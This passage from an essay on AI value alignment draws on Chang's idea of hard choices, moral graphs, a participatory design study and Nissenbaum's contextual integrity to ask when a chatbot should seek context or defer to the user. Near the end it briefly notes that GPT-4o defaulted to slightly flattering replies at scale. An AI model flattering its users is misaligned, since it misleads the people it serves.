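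Chang applies the idea to AI in *Human in the Loop!* (2024). She criticises designers for ignoring parity and proposes that systems identify hard choices and bring people into them. A system that always outputs a ranking makes the commitment on the person's behalf, usually without anyone noticing. If the two hospital messages are on a par for a woman, a longer transcript would not show which was right, because that depends partly on a decision she has not yet made.

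The moral graph handles conflict differently. Klingefjord and colleagues borrow another of Chang's ideas, a more comprehensive value. For example, respect for the person one is talking to might explain when honesty should outweigh tact. When they find no such value, which happened about 4% of the time, they leave the conflict out of the graph and leave the decision to the model. On Chang's view, some of those conflicts should go back to the person whose life they concern.

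Her proposal rests on a disputed theory of value, and it needs a way to detect hard choices. Forced comparisons cannot detect them, and distributional preference learning shows only where annotators are inconsistent. A cautious designer could have the system let people choose whenever it cannot tell which option is better. This would also cover cases where the system simply lacks information, but doing it too often would hand back most of the work that people wanted help with.

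*Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026) explored what people would do with more control, which *Human in the Loop!* doesn't test. Its 12 participants were researchers who used language models in their work. They kept a diary of moments when a model's response did not fit the situation. Then, in workshops of about three hours, they identified the values at risk and designed ways to respond.

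Participants seldom described problems with the model as violations of an abstract value. More often, they said it had given an unexpected response, missed a requirement of the task, or behaved in a socially awkward way. They connected these episodes with values such as research integrity and sustainability only on reflection. Some wanted maps or sliders to help them understand and adjust the model. Others saw choosing not to use it as a response in itself, which a comparison between two replies cannot record.

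Arzberger and colleagues recruited through their own academic networks, and the participants imagined interfaces rather than using them. The study therefore suggests what some well-informed people want, but it did not test whether the designs would improve a model's behaviour. Participation also takes time, which some people have less of than others. A daughter writing from a hospital car park, for example, would have little time to adjust sliders. Li warns that participation leaves communities to do the work of articulating their values, so groups that are better able to organise may get better systems.

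### When gathering context does harm

Keeping richer records and asking more questions can both burden people more than the slight annoyance assumed in the arithmetic above. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and *Privacy in Context* (2010), explains why. Nissenbaum argues that privacy consists in information flowing according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, rather than in secrecy or control over information, which are the more common views. To judge a flow, one has to know who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is passed on.

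Sharing information that was proper in one setting can become a violation of privacy if the recipient or the terms change. A daughter may tell her doctor in confidence about her father's violence so that the doctor can treat her. If the doctor's software passes the same sentences to an AI company to improve a chatbot, the information is unchanged, but the recipient and the terms are different. The sentences also concern the father, and perhaps a brother who never agreed to appear in training data.

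Many people want certain things to stay within a family or a consulting room. A developer who tried to record everything relevant to people's values might therefore violate one of those values, and collecting more data could not solve the problem. This gives some moral support to the claim that some context cannot be recovered, since it may be wrong to collect it.

Nissenbaum holds that a new flow of information can be justified, even when it breaks existing norms, if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one, as when a hospital shares records to trace an infection. A rough test for a chatbot is whether any likely answer to a question would change its reply. If none would, asking has no benefit that could justify the intrusion. Asking the woman whether she has made up her mind passes this test, but asking for her childhood history before drafting three lines probably does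 not. A good reason to ask a question does not entitle the company to keep the answer for other uses.

### Matching the response to the stakes

The earlier calculation assumed that the chatbot would send the message itself. Suppose that it only drafts one, and that a woman who receives the wrong draft can ask for the other, which costs her a minute and lowers the value of the outcome from 10 to 9. Drafting the short message now gives an average of

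0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8.

Perfect information would raise this only to 10, so a question that subtracts 1 is no longer worth asking. For minor, reversible acts, a system does better to follow written principles and the norms of its role, state its assumptions, and let the person correct them. The correction supplies context when it becomes relevant, so the system doesn't have to interview the person beforehand.

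Before an agent takes a high-stakes or irreversible action, such as sending a message, canceling a relative's flight or moving money, it should ask about whatever could change the decision and get the person's approval. Firm rules also make more sense for these actions, because a predictable refusal usually does less damage than a confident mistake. Where the options may be on a par, the person should choose even if the system could predict her choice accurately, because predicting her choice does not commit her to it.

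It can be hard to judge from the text alone whether an action can be undone. The woman can delete an unwanted note about visiting her father, but she will already have read it, and for a daughter who has struggled to reach her decision, reading it may be the main harm. Scale also matters, because a slightly flattering reply does little harm to one user, but setting a default that produces millions of them is a major decision, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. A developer can let a model improvise in a single draft but should still scrutinize that default as closely as any high-stakes act, using richer evidence about people's reasons and giving a say to those who will live with the result.
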